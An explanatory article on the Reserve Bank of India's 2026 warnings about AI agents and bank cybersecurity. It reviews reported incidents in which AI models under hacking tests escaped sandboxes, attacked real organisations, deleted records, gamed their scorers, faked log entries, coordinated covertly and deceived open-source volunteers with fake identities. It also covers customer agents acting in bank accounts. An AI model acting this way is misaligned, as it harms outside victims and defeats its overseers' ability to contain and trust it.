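# The Reserve Bank of India's October 2026 warning on AI agents and bank cybersecurity

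## What did the RBI governor say, and what did he mean?

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, sets interest rates and supervises banks. In October 2026 its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said that Indian banks were closing weaknesses in their IT systems. He also cited reports that AI agents running in test mode had attacked banks abroad and stolen data. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or using websites.

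No transcript of the remark has been found. The day, occasion and exact words are unclear, and Malhotra could have made it in a speech, an interview or an answer to a reporter. Any close reading therefore relies on a paraphrase. If he used the word "malicious", that would clarify a good deal about what he thought these agents were, but a headline writer may have chosen it.

Even in paraphrase, the remark contains three separate claims, and Malhotra did not vouch for all of them.

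The governor's claim that Indian banks are closing weaknesses is his own assertion, though he is well placed to make it because his inspectors examine those banks. It doesn't specify how many weaknesses there were, how serious they were, which banks had them or how much work remains. VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026), a Reuters story of 30 October, reported that the RBI had warned banks about rising attacks on financial infrastructure and demanded proof that they were complying with existing rules. A supervisor can believe that the work is under way and still want proof, but the governor's remark does not mean that the weaknesses have all been fixed.

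Malhotra attributed to reports both the claim that AI agents attacked banks abroad and the claim that data was stolen. The theft claim needs its own evidence, because an attack can fail, and an intruder can get in without taking anything. Malhotra may have known more than the newspapers did, since central bank governors talk to foreign supervisors in private. But he pointed to reports, and his repeating them does not make them stronger evidence.

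### What "test mode" could mean

AI developers test their models in computer systems meant to be closed off from the outside world. The most natural reading of "test mode" is that a developer was running such a test, the system turned out not to be closed, and the model's actions affected real banks. Developers had disclosed similar escapes before October, but that alone does not establish that any of the victims was a bank.

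The phrase could also describe other events. A bank might test its own agent on live customer records and find that it had copied some of them to the wrong place. A criminal gang might try out an agent on a few foreign banks before using it in earnest. Or a bank might hire a security firm to test its defences by using an agent to steal data from it.

It matters which of these Malhotra had in mind. If a model escaped its developer's control, probably no person meant the bank any harm, so "malicious" is a poor description, and the bank needs the same defences as against any other intruder. If the bank's own trial went wrong, the remedy is to give the agent less access. If criminals were practising, "malicious" is accurate and the real attack is still to come.

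The first half of Malhotra's remark hints that he may have meant outside attackers rather than banks' own AI. He talked about banks closing weaknesses in their systems, which makes most sense as a defence against outsiders, because a bank would restrain its own software mainly by other means. But he has also expressed concern about how banks use AI themselves, including in his speech of 3 October, discussed below.

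### Weaknesses, and how a bank closes them

Instead of "weakness", security specialists use the more precise term "vulnerability", which means a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do something they aren't authorized to do. For example, a bank's website might show each customer's statement at an address ending in the account number, without the server checking who is requesting it. The missing check is a vulnerability because it lets anyone read a stranger's statement by changing the number.

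The vulnerability does no damage until someone finds it and works out how to use it. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. Here it would be a short script that tries every possible account number and saves whatever comes back. The bank can fix the vulnerability with a patch, a software change that removes it. Here the patch is a few lines of code that compare the account number with the login.

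Writing those lines might take minutes, but putting them into service can take far longer because the bank has to check that the change doesn't break something else. If the flaw is in software the bank bought, it may also have to wait for the supplier to write the patch. The exploit still works until the patch is in service. New software also brings new flaws, so a bank never finishes "closing weaknesses".

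Some intruders don't need a vulnerability because they have stolen credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that a person or program uses to prove its identity. A patch can't stop an intruder from using a stolen password, so the bank has to notice the theft, cancel the password and issue a new one.

If a customer gives an AI agent the login to a bank account, the agent is not an intruder in the ordinary sense, but it could still make payments the customer never intended. Swaminathan J., a deputy governor of the RBI, raised this problem in a speech that the RBI posted in December 2026. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reported that he imagined a customer who asks an AI assistant to analyse a month's spending. Does that request also permit the assistant to buy something or move money? And how would a bank's monitoring system distinguish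 a payment the customer wanted from one the customer never intended, if both were made with the customer's genuine credentials?

The last term, API, is short for application programming interface, the link through which one firm's software sends instructions or requests to another's. When someone pays a shopkeeper by phone, the payment app sends a request through an API, and other computers check the payer's authority and move the money from one bank account to another. APIs also carry credentials, usually a digital key that identifies the firm making the request. Anyone who gets hold of that key may be able to send requests that appear to come from the firm. So a careless partner can expose a bank even if the bank's own software is excellent.

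### What the RBI can do about it

Unlike many others who warn about AI and hacking, Malhotra can do something about it, at least inside India. The RBI supervises banks, payment operators and non-bank lenders (known in India as NBFCs), which lend without a banking licence. These firms are together called "regulated entities". Under the Banking Regulation Act of 1949, the RBI can inspect banks, fine them and give them binding directions.

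The RBI can also restrict a bank's growth. In April 2024 it barred Kotak Mahindra Bank, a large private lender, from taking on new customers through its online and mobile channels and from issuing new credit cards. Its examiners had found serious deficiencies in the bank's IT, including its patch management and user access controls. The restrictions lasted until February 2025. Indian bank executives will probably remember that case when the governor mentions IT weaknesses.

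The other half of his remark concerns matters outside his authority. The RBI cannot inspect a foreign bank's operations in its home country, and it does not supervise the companies in San Francisco or Hangzhou that build the models. It can respond to news of an attack abroad by making Indian banks prepare for one.

Malhotra was a civil servant before he took over the RBI in December 2024, most recently as revenue secretary, the finance ministry official in charge of taxes. He studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and public policy at Princeton. That background makes him more familiar with the subject than most central bankers, but it does not give him first-hand knowledge of what happened at banks overseas.

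### How much runs on digital payments

A failure of banks' computers could do more harm in India than in most countries, because so many everyday payments there pass through those computers. Most of those payments use the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a system that moves money between bank accounts within seconds, usually from a phone. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs it.

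In his New Indian Express column *Fear is the key*, Shankkar Aiyar (2026) cited NPCI figures showing that Indians made 24.72 billion UPI payments in November 2026, worth 31.13 lakh crore (31.13 trillion) rupees. That is an average of 824 million payments a day, or about 9,500 a second. UPI carried 86.7% of all payment transactions in the first half of 2026, and India now accounts for nearly half of the world's real-time payments.

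The average UPI payment is roughly 1,260 rupees, and people use it for things like groceries, fares and phone bills. UPI's 86.7% share is by number of transactions. Its share by value is much lower, because companies and banks send their large transfers over other systems. The 86.7% figure therefore overstates UPI's role in moving large sums, but it is the right one to use if the concern is whether people can make everyday purchases.

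UPI handles about 34 million payments in an average hour, worth some 43 billion rupees. An attack on one bank would stop only the payments to or from its accounts, but for a large bank that is a lot of payments. It would also affect customers of other banks, such as a shopkeeper whose own bank is working normally but whose customer cannot pay. This helps explain why the governor discusses cyberattacks alongside financial crises.

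### From July to December

Malhotra had already raised the subject on 14 July, when he held the RBI's half-yearly meeting with the heads of the public sector banks and some private ones. Four deputy governors and the executive directors responsible for supervision and enforcement were among the others who attended, according to Prokerala's *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (2026). His main message on AI was that banks should use it to reach more people, cut costs and serve customers better, provided they also had robust cybersecurity, strong internal controls and safeguards against fraud and misuse of customer data.

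ANI's *RBI Governor Urges Banks to Adopt AI, Strengthen Cybersecurity* (2026) listed some of the projects on the agenda, including MuleHunter and the Unified Lending Interface. MuleHunter is an AI system for spotting "mule" accounts, through which criminals pass stolen money. The Unified Lending Interface gives lenders data about borrowers through APIs. Together, the projects suggest that the RBI that summer was promoting AI as a defence while also encouraging more of the connections that need protection.

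Four weeks later, on 11 August, he gave the opening address at FIBAC, an annual banking conference in Mumbai. Much of the speech, *Winning in the AI Era* (Malhotra, 2026), was optimistic. He said AI could change how banks judge risk, grant credit and deal with customers, and that India could build on its existing public digital systems, such as UPI and the Aadhaar identity number. The line that got the most attention was "It is AI and AI alone that can help limit AI frauds" (quoted in Outlook Business, 2026).

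Malhotra argued that fraud detection based on fixed rules cannot keep pace with criminals. For example, a rule might hold any transfer above 50,000 rupees to a new payee after midnight, but a fraudster who works out the rule can avoid it by sending 49,000 rupees at noon. A machine-learning system compares each payment with the customer's usual behaviour and can flag unusual ones even if they break no rule. He wanted banks to do this in real time, before the money leaves the account.

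He is right about the rules, but "alone" is an overstatement. A bank can also cap the size of a first payment to a new payee, delay it for a few hours, or phone the customer, all without AI. The AI also makes mistakes. If a system wrongly flagged one in every thousand legitimate UPI payments, it would flag about 824,000 of them a day.

The difference between fraud and intrusion matters more for the October remark. In a typical fraud, someone tricks a customer into paying, and the bank's computers work as designed. The agents in the October reports supposedly attacked the banks' own systems and took data. Watching payments for odd patterns does little to stop such attacks, because copying a database involves no payment. So we can't infer from the FIBAC line what Malhotra thinks banks should do about AI agents. The phrase "closing weaknesses" is closer to an answer.

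Deccan Chronicle's *Geopolitical, Trade Uncertainties, Cyber Risks Major Risks To Financial System* (2026) reports that on the same day he named cyber risk among the main medium-term dangers to the financial system, along with wars, trade disputes and high public debt in rich countries. He seems to be both enthusiastic, as in the FIBAC address, and pessimistic, as in these remarks, depending on the question.

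### Two remarks in October, or one?

On Saturday 3 October, Malhotra told the Kautilya Economic Conclave in New Delhi that the next financial crisis could start with a geopolitical event, a cyberattack or a technological failure rather than in a bank. Stan (2026) reported in *RBI chief says next financial crisis may start with a cyberattack* that Malhotra singled out AI for making cyber risks worse. He added that AI brings its own risks from faulty models, reliance on outside suppliers and weaker human oversight. He considered Indian banks healthy and well funded, but said "today's resilience may not necessarily imply tomorrow's immunity".

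The points about faulty models and oversight concern AI that banks have chosen to use, so "test mode" may have referred to a bank's own trial.

He also discussed AI in a third sense in the speech, as something investors had bid up. He warned that a slowdown in AI spending could cause a sharp fall in share prices, though IANS's *India well placed amid global AI risks, strong fundamentals offer resilience* (2026) reported his view that such a correction in rich countries might send capital towards India. Headlines from that autumn that mention the governor and "AI risks" may therefore be about either hackers or the stock market.

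It is unclear whether the governor also made his remark about AI agents in test mode in this speech. The topic would have fit, but Stan's account, which covers both cyberattacks and AI, doesn't mention agents, tests or stolen data. The governor also held a press conference four days later, on 7 October, after the RBI's interest rate decision. Business Standard's *High liquidity no concern for NBFC asset quality, says RBI Governor* (2026) reports that he said there that he saw no trouble in the loans of non-bank lenders. He could have mentioned AI agents in answer to a question at that press conference, or on some other day in October, and there is no good basis for choosing among these occasions.

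Another October remark has the same problem. Aiyar writes that Malhotra called cyber risk "the most significant" for central bankers that month, but doesn't give the day. For now, this remark and the one about AI agents are best treated as separate, though they may have come from the same event, since hearing that agents had stolen data from foreign banks could have prompted such strong wording. The remark could also have come from the conclave speech. That match is a little awkward, because Hindustan Times' *Global debt, AI risks among 5 financial stability threats* (2026) described a list on 3 October that put AI-driven cyber risk beside global debt, stretched asset prices, high leverage and private credit, although a speaker can list five dangers and then call one the greatest.

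If the governor mentioned the reports of AI agents when he ranked cyber risk so high, they were part of his case for the ranking, and any doubt about them weakens that case. If he made the two remarks on different days, the ranking may rest entirely on other grounds, such as conventional hacking of banks.

The RBI itself has since taken a similar view to its governor's. In November, Telangana Today's *AI-enabled cyber attacks biggest near-term challenge for banks, says RBI* (2026) reported that the central bank had identified AI-enabled attacks as the largest near-term cyber threat to Indian banking. It also credited the banks with better management of cyber risk, which is consistent with what Malhotra said in October about weaknesses. However, "AI-enabled" is a wider category than his test-mode agents, because it includes a human criminal who uses a chatbot to write a more convincing email.

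Malhotra raised the subject again on Friday 4 December. According to Aiyar, he again singled out cyber risk as the greatest worry, this time in a system that has grown interconnected and borderless. "Borderless" may be the best available clue to why he mentioned attacks on other countries' banks. Banks around the world buy much of their software from the same suppliers, so an exploit that works on a bank abroad will also work on an Indian bank running the same unpatched program.

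## Have AI agents under test broken into real systems?

Yes, this has happened several times. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models it was testing had also targeted real people and organizations, without success. The developers have revealed what business some of the victims are in, and none of those is a bank or other financial firm. But most victims remain unnamed, so outsiders can't rule out that a financial firm was among them.

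Developers run these tests to measure how good a model is at hacking and decide what safeguards it needs before release. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the tester hides a piece of secret text (the flag) on another machine and tells the model to break in and fetch it. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop the public version of a model from helping with attacks, because the filters would hide what it can do. The model under test therefore has fewer restraints than usual and instructions to attack something, so the safety of outside systems depends on the test environment keeping it contained.

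### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This is the best documented of the cases, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

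OpenAI had given the agents no direct internet access. They could reach an internal server that held software packages for them to install, and that server was connected to the internet so that it could download the packages. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the server and reached the internet through it. In most of the later cases, agents did not have to break through a restriction like this, because someone had left access open.

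The agents were also supposed to work alone, but they used the same server to leave each other messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

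The agents were looking for files on Hugging Face that would show how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had already found a way to produce the correct flag without doing the task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so these agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and received full marks.

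According to OpenAI's separate technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported, according to the security company Elastic, that the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to hacking challenges, held in five datasets. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used someone's account at a storage company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Hugging Face, Modal and Organization 1 are not financial businesses.

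Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems, that its own AI-assisted monitoring had caught the agent, and that it had informed law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about unusual activity in its own network. By 20 July its staff had connected that activity to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

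OpenAI had earlier chances to catch this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents generated so much traffic that the package server went down. The security team rebuilt it, testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

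In explaining the incident, OpenAI said its agents had increasingly cheated in elaborate ways during training, for example by hunting for hidden files or the code that graded them, and that the training had rewarded some of this. The agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks and readily took on goals that other agents passed to them. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests, and it later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company called the incident a "warning shot", tightened the isolation of its test systems and put its largest planned training run on hold.

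### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported three break-ins found in a search of 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in a batch of records that the first search had missed. Its fuller assessment in September covered all four. By then the company had searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

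All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same contractor, identified in the July report as Irregular. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems were off limits. The internet connection was in fact open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two firms, and neither had noticed.

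In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious harm. The fictional target in the exercise happened to have the same name as a real company's web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it found the real one and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. According to the September assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

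Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

The model had needed an email address to publish on PyPI, and had tried to get a phone number so that it could obtain one. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service. Of the incidents in these developers' published accounts, this comes closest to involving the financial system, and the model was trying to buy something rather than attack a payment company.

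An unreleased research model, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's online application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others, but its preliminary view is that it was no worse.

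Anthropic tried to notify the three organizations affected in the July cases on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but these two would presumably never have known if Anthropic hadn't gone looking. A lack of complaints from banks is therefore weak evidence that no test has affected a bank. Anthropic has not revealed what business its models' victims were in, except for the security company.

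### Meta, Google and a shared contractor

Less than a week after Anthropic's first report, Meta confirmed a case of its own. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a CNN story by Gold, reported that a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access during an evaluation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) quoted Meta as saying that the model then exploited a vulnerability in "a third-party service".

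Meta has explained much less than OpenAI or Anthropic. In an NPR interview, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" and noted that it didn't name the victim. It is unclear whether the model took any data, who spotted the intrusion, or whether the victim had anything to do with finance. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

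OpenAI disclosed a second case at about the same time, also from a test run by Irregular. Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog tracks "accidental cyberattacks", quoted the company's account. A fictional target's name matched a real web address, the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model exploited the real website. The Claude Opus 4.7 case was very similar. The two developers may even have used the same exercise and hit the same company, so adding up their victims could count that company twice.

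Google's cases happened in May but became public only on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. The task was again a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. Google explained that its Gemini model had found public information online and guessed credentials to enter three websites it mistook for part of the test, according to *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) in The Straits Times, which carried the Journal's story. In a more detailed Journal passage that Willison quotes, the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials left in a public repository in the other two.

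According to Google, Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini retrieved no information from the systems it entered. Google has not publicly identified the three companies or their industries.

TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) put the delay in its headline. Google had known since July, but it told the Journal that the hacks didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped immediately. The model may have done no harm, but if every developer applied this standard, the public and regulators such as Malhotra would learn only of break-ins that the developer considered harmful.

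All of the cases from Anthropic, Meta and Google, and one of OpenAI's, involved Irregular's test environments. The disclosures therefore seem somewhat less alarming as evidence of how often test environments leak, since one contractor's mistake could affect each of its clients. The shared contractor doesn't explain what the models did once they were outside those environments.

### The UK institute's tests

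The AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, gave the agents internet access on purpose. It had also disabled the developers' filters against hacking.

According to its technical paper, which Willison quotes, the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. One attempt could contain several instances, so the share of attempts that went wrong isn't necessarily 19 out of 122. Most of the reported incidents involved Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

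In the worst incident, Mythos 5 came across an open-source software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of its challenge. It tried to get the volunteers who run the project to accept malicious code, writing to them under invented identities and setting up a second account to vouch for the first. When someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, then used the second account to back up the denial. It planned to wait a few minutes before sending the second message so that the support would look independent.

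The volunteers did not accept the code. The institute described the attempts as unsuccessful and knew of no real-world harm, although the agent briefly got access to an isolated system where a user suspicious of the code was examining it. There is no sign that any of the targets was a financial firm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an in-depth analysis of the episode. The company's September assessment covers only the other four incidents.

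In this case, the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and some of them still targeted outsiders. This weakens the most reassuring explanation of the other cases, that the models attacked real systems only because their developers had told them they had no internet access. The institute is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people.

### Agents that were not in hacking tests

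Another group of cases, which came to light in September and October, is different because nobody had asked the agents to break into anything. Most involved OpenAI agents that were in training or doing ordinary work such as web research.

Researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found that OpenAI agents had spent weeks using public wikis as message boards, exchanging thousands of messages about their tasks. The agents seem to have been working on a test of web research. Three of the researchers later reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May.

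According to Willison, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. It found edits by OpenAI agents, some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic, including hundreds of thousands of data queries. Much of this activity was closer to a nuisance than a break-in.

The Australian case was more serious. Willison quotes a New York Times report from the Australian parliament on 6 October, which refers to a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Mr. Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had since added monitoring so that staff could halt training at once if models used the internet in ways they weren't supposed to. This suggests that the agents involved were in training, which a layman might arguably call "test mode". The story was in the news the month Malhotra spoke, although Medicare is not a bank.

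In a milder case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, the New York Times reported. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

### Is "malicious" the right word?

"Malicious" is a poor description of these cases. The developers had set the models a puzzle, and they broke into real systems while trying to solve it. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had any goal beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's agents were trying to improve a test score. If Malhotra did use the word, he was using it loosely or had other events in mind.

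The models were still partly to blame, and Anthropic now faults them more than it did at first. In July it attributed the incidents mostly to faulty arrangements, saying that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had believed it. In September it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faults them for biased reasoning, meaning that they disregarded or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and for recklessness, a willingness to do harmful things in the narrow pursuit of a task.

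The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in its run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might be doing harm, but it mostly continued anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model that had not done the preceding hours of work. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. So the model was capable of interpreting the evidence correctly, but something about being deep in the task seems to have made it less likely to do so.

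Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise, hardly ever reconsidering this. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic's newer models do better, but still not well. In a simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it's hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

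Most of this behavior is better described as reckless than malicious, like that of a driver who runs a red light without wanting to hit anybody but is still to blame for the crash.

Anthropic also found that its models never tried to conceal what they had done. That finding covers only Anthropic's four incidents and comes from the company that built the models. Anthropic has since given METR access for an independent investigation.

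The OpenAI case is less clear. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in anyway, though some refused. At least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. When the agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. But the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. They warned that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view, so their account may be too favorable to the agents.

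The British case is the hardest to excuse because the agent lied to volunteers about malware. It did so to complete an exercise, and probably didn't intend to hurt them.

The main argument against worrying about the word is that intent matters little to the victim. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside investigators. It did much of this before it knew whose agent had broken in or why. A bank would have to do the same, and its customers' data would be just as exposed whatever the intent.

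The bank's defences would also be the same. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued that the OpenAI case was mainly a failure of containment, and that the security basics of the past three decades still decide who gets breached. Anthropic's first three incidents support the second point, since by its account the models got in by basic means such as weak passwords. The Hugging Face case is a partial exception, because the agents there also used previously unknown flaws.

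The victim's view therefore seems right for the first day or two, but intent starts to matter after that. Once OpenAI had recognized its own agents, it could shut them down, compare evidence with Hugging Face and help work out what they had taken. A criminal gang would do none of that, and might sell the data or demand a ransom for it. Intent also affects what the next attack will look like. OpenAI expects comparable capabilities to spread and some people to use them for deliberate attacks. Gemini reportedly withdrew when it found that its targets were real companies, but an agent sent by a criminal to rob a bank would have no reason to withdraw.

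## Have AI agents attacked banks outside India?

Criminals have used AI agents against banks in several countries outside India. In South Korea, they exposed the data of about 68,000 people in late September and early October 2026. But there appears to be no public report of the kind of incident Malhotra described, in which an AI agent under test took data from a bank.

That autumn, reports about banks and AI agents used similar words for very different events. Some were about models that had left a developer's test environment, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Others were about agents that customers used to access their own accounts, or about criminals who used AI tools to break in.

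If a model escaped from a test and targeted a bank, the bank's logs would show the same activity as for any other intruder, such as scanning servers, guessing passwords or copying a database. The staff would have no way of knowing it came from a test until the developer contacted them. The developer would be responsible, perhaps with the contractor that set up the test.

A criminal gang's AI tool leaves much the same traces as a laboratory's, so a bank probably couldn't tell which of them was behind an intrusion for the first few hours. If it was a gang, the gang is responsible for the crime, but the bank may still have to explain to its supervisor why it hadn't installed a patch.

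A customer's agent logs in with the correct password, which the customer gave it, so it doesn't need to break in. The bank may notice nothing, or only that the customer seems to be clicking unusually fast. If the agent then makes a payment the customer didn't want, it is much harder to say who is responsible than after a break-in, because the customer shared a password, the agent's maker built software that misread an instruction, and the bank let the payment through.

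### Agents in American bank accounts

On 22 October, Madison Mills of the news site Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that major US banks were detecting unauthorized third-party AI agents inside customer accounts. "Unauthorized" here means that the bank had not agreed to the agent's access, although the customer had generally given permission and supplied the login. Most banks require that a human log in. Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many of the cases involve customers who give their login to an agent the bank hasn't vetted, which breaks the bank's terms of service.

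Mills didn't say how many banks had found such agents, or how many agents or accounts were involved. She named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among those trying to contain the risk, and wrote that some of the banks knew of unauthorized access. Her story is based on bank executives and other people she doesn't name, not on a survey or study. It reports no stolen money or leaked data.

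Besides agents that logged in, banks tracked some that contacted call centres or appeared to do things their users hadn't asked for. The claim about unrequested actions is the most alarming in the story and also the weakest, because Mills's sources also told her that many banks can't tell whether a customer is directing an agent. Those banks would have trouble knowing that an agent had acted on its own. A customer's complaint might reveal it, but Mills doesn't describe one.

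Banks have responded mainly by blocking third-party agents, as Morgan Stanley has begun to do, or restricting them, as JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are doing. Banks are also rewriting their terms of service and drawing up "day after" plans for securing accounts or restoring customers' access if something goes badly wrong.

Morgan Stanley told Axios that it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This may not be a denial of the story, because an agent that logs in at its owner's request isn't rogue in the usual sense. The bank could have seen many such agents and its statement would still be true.

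When executives called the situation horrifying, they were talking mostly about what an agent with the power to move money might do. Banks may also have a commercial reason to dislike these agents, since one that compares savings rates could move a customer's deposit to a competitor. The security worry could still be valid, but this possible motive is a reason to want some figures before accepting the executives' description.

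### What did the customer actually want?

Swaminathan, the RBI deputy governor, described the same problem from a supervisor's perspective in the speech the RBI published on 7 December. He used the example of the assistant that is asked only to analyse a month's spending.

A bank first checks who is making a payment request. It may ask for a password and a one-time code, and look at which phone or computer the request comes from. An agent can pass this check because it has the password, can read the code if the customer has given it access to text messages, and uses the customer's own device if it runs in their browser.

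The bank then checks whether the payment looks normal for that customer. An agent's payment can pass this check too, even if the customer didn't want it. Suppose a customer asks an agent to look for a cheaper broadband contract, wanting only a list of offers, and the agent signs up for one and pays 900 rupees. The amount and the payee are ordinary, and the bank has no record of the customer's conversation with the agent.

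Better fraud detection would therefore solve only part of the problem. A bank might learn to recognize that software is operating an account, for instance from the speed of the clicks. But the bank can't tell whether the customer wanted a particular payment without knowing what the customer asked the agent to do, and only the customer and the agent's provider know that.

Prokerala reported that Swaminathan proposed that banks establish what each agent is allowed to do, enforce those limits, and let customers monitor, restrict or withdraw the permission. This would be much easier if the agent had its own credentials. The bank could issue a digital key that lets the agent read statements but not pay anyone, and cancel the key without changing the customer's password.

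Most US banks already allow this kind of read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills, and budgeting apps such as Quicken have used it for years. India's account aggregators are similar. These licensed firms pass a customer's financial records to a lender with the customer's consent, but they cannot move money.

Read-only access would be enough for the customer in Swaminathan's example, who only wanted an analysis, but not for someone who wants an agent to pay bills. For payments, the bank could set a spending limit or ask the customer to approve each one, though frequent approvals would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. The bank also can't stop a customer from giving an agent the full password anyway.

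Swaminathan argued that "the answer is not to resist greater autonomy" but to make sure safeguards keep up with it. For now the American banks are mostly resisting, although several executives told Mills they would have to compromise because customers will want to use agents.

None of this settles who pays for a mistake. American rules generally require a bank to refund an electronic transfer the customer didn't authorize. But if the customer gave someone their login, that person's transfers usually count as authorized, even ones the customer hadn't agreed to, until the customer tells the bank otherwise. It isn't obvious how a rule written about people applies to software. Under the RBI's 2017 rules on unauthorized transactions, a customer who had shared a password similarly bore the loss until they reported it.

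Swaminathan said that institutions "cannot delegate responsibility for the consequences" when they delegate tasks to technology. That is clear enough for an agent the bank runs, but it offers little guidance on an agent the bank never chose and may not know is there.

### The South Korean break-ins

The best match for Malhotra's description is a series of attacks on South Korean banks that came to light on 30 September. By 6 October, the attacks were known to have affected at least seven financial institutions and at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing history. Smalley called the attacks the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

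The attack reached seven institutions, but the damage varied greatly between them. Lee (2026), in the explainer *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, reported that it affected about 25,000 customers at Shinhan Bank, but only 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank, which are two of the country's biggest banks. More than 40,000 of the people affected were therefore presumably customers of other firms.

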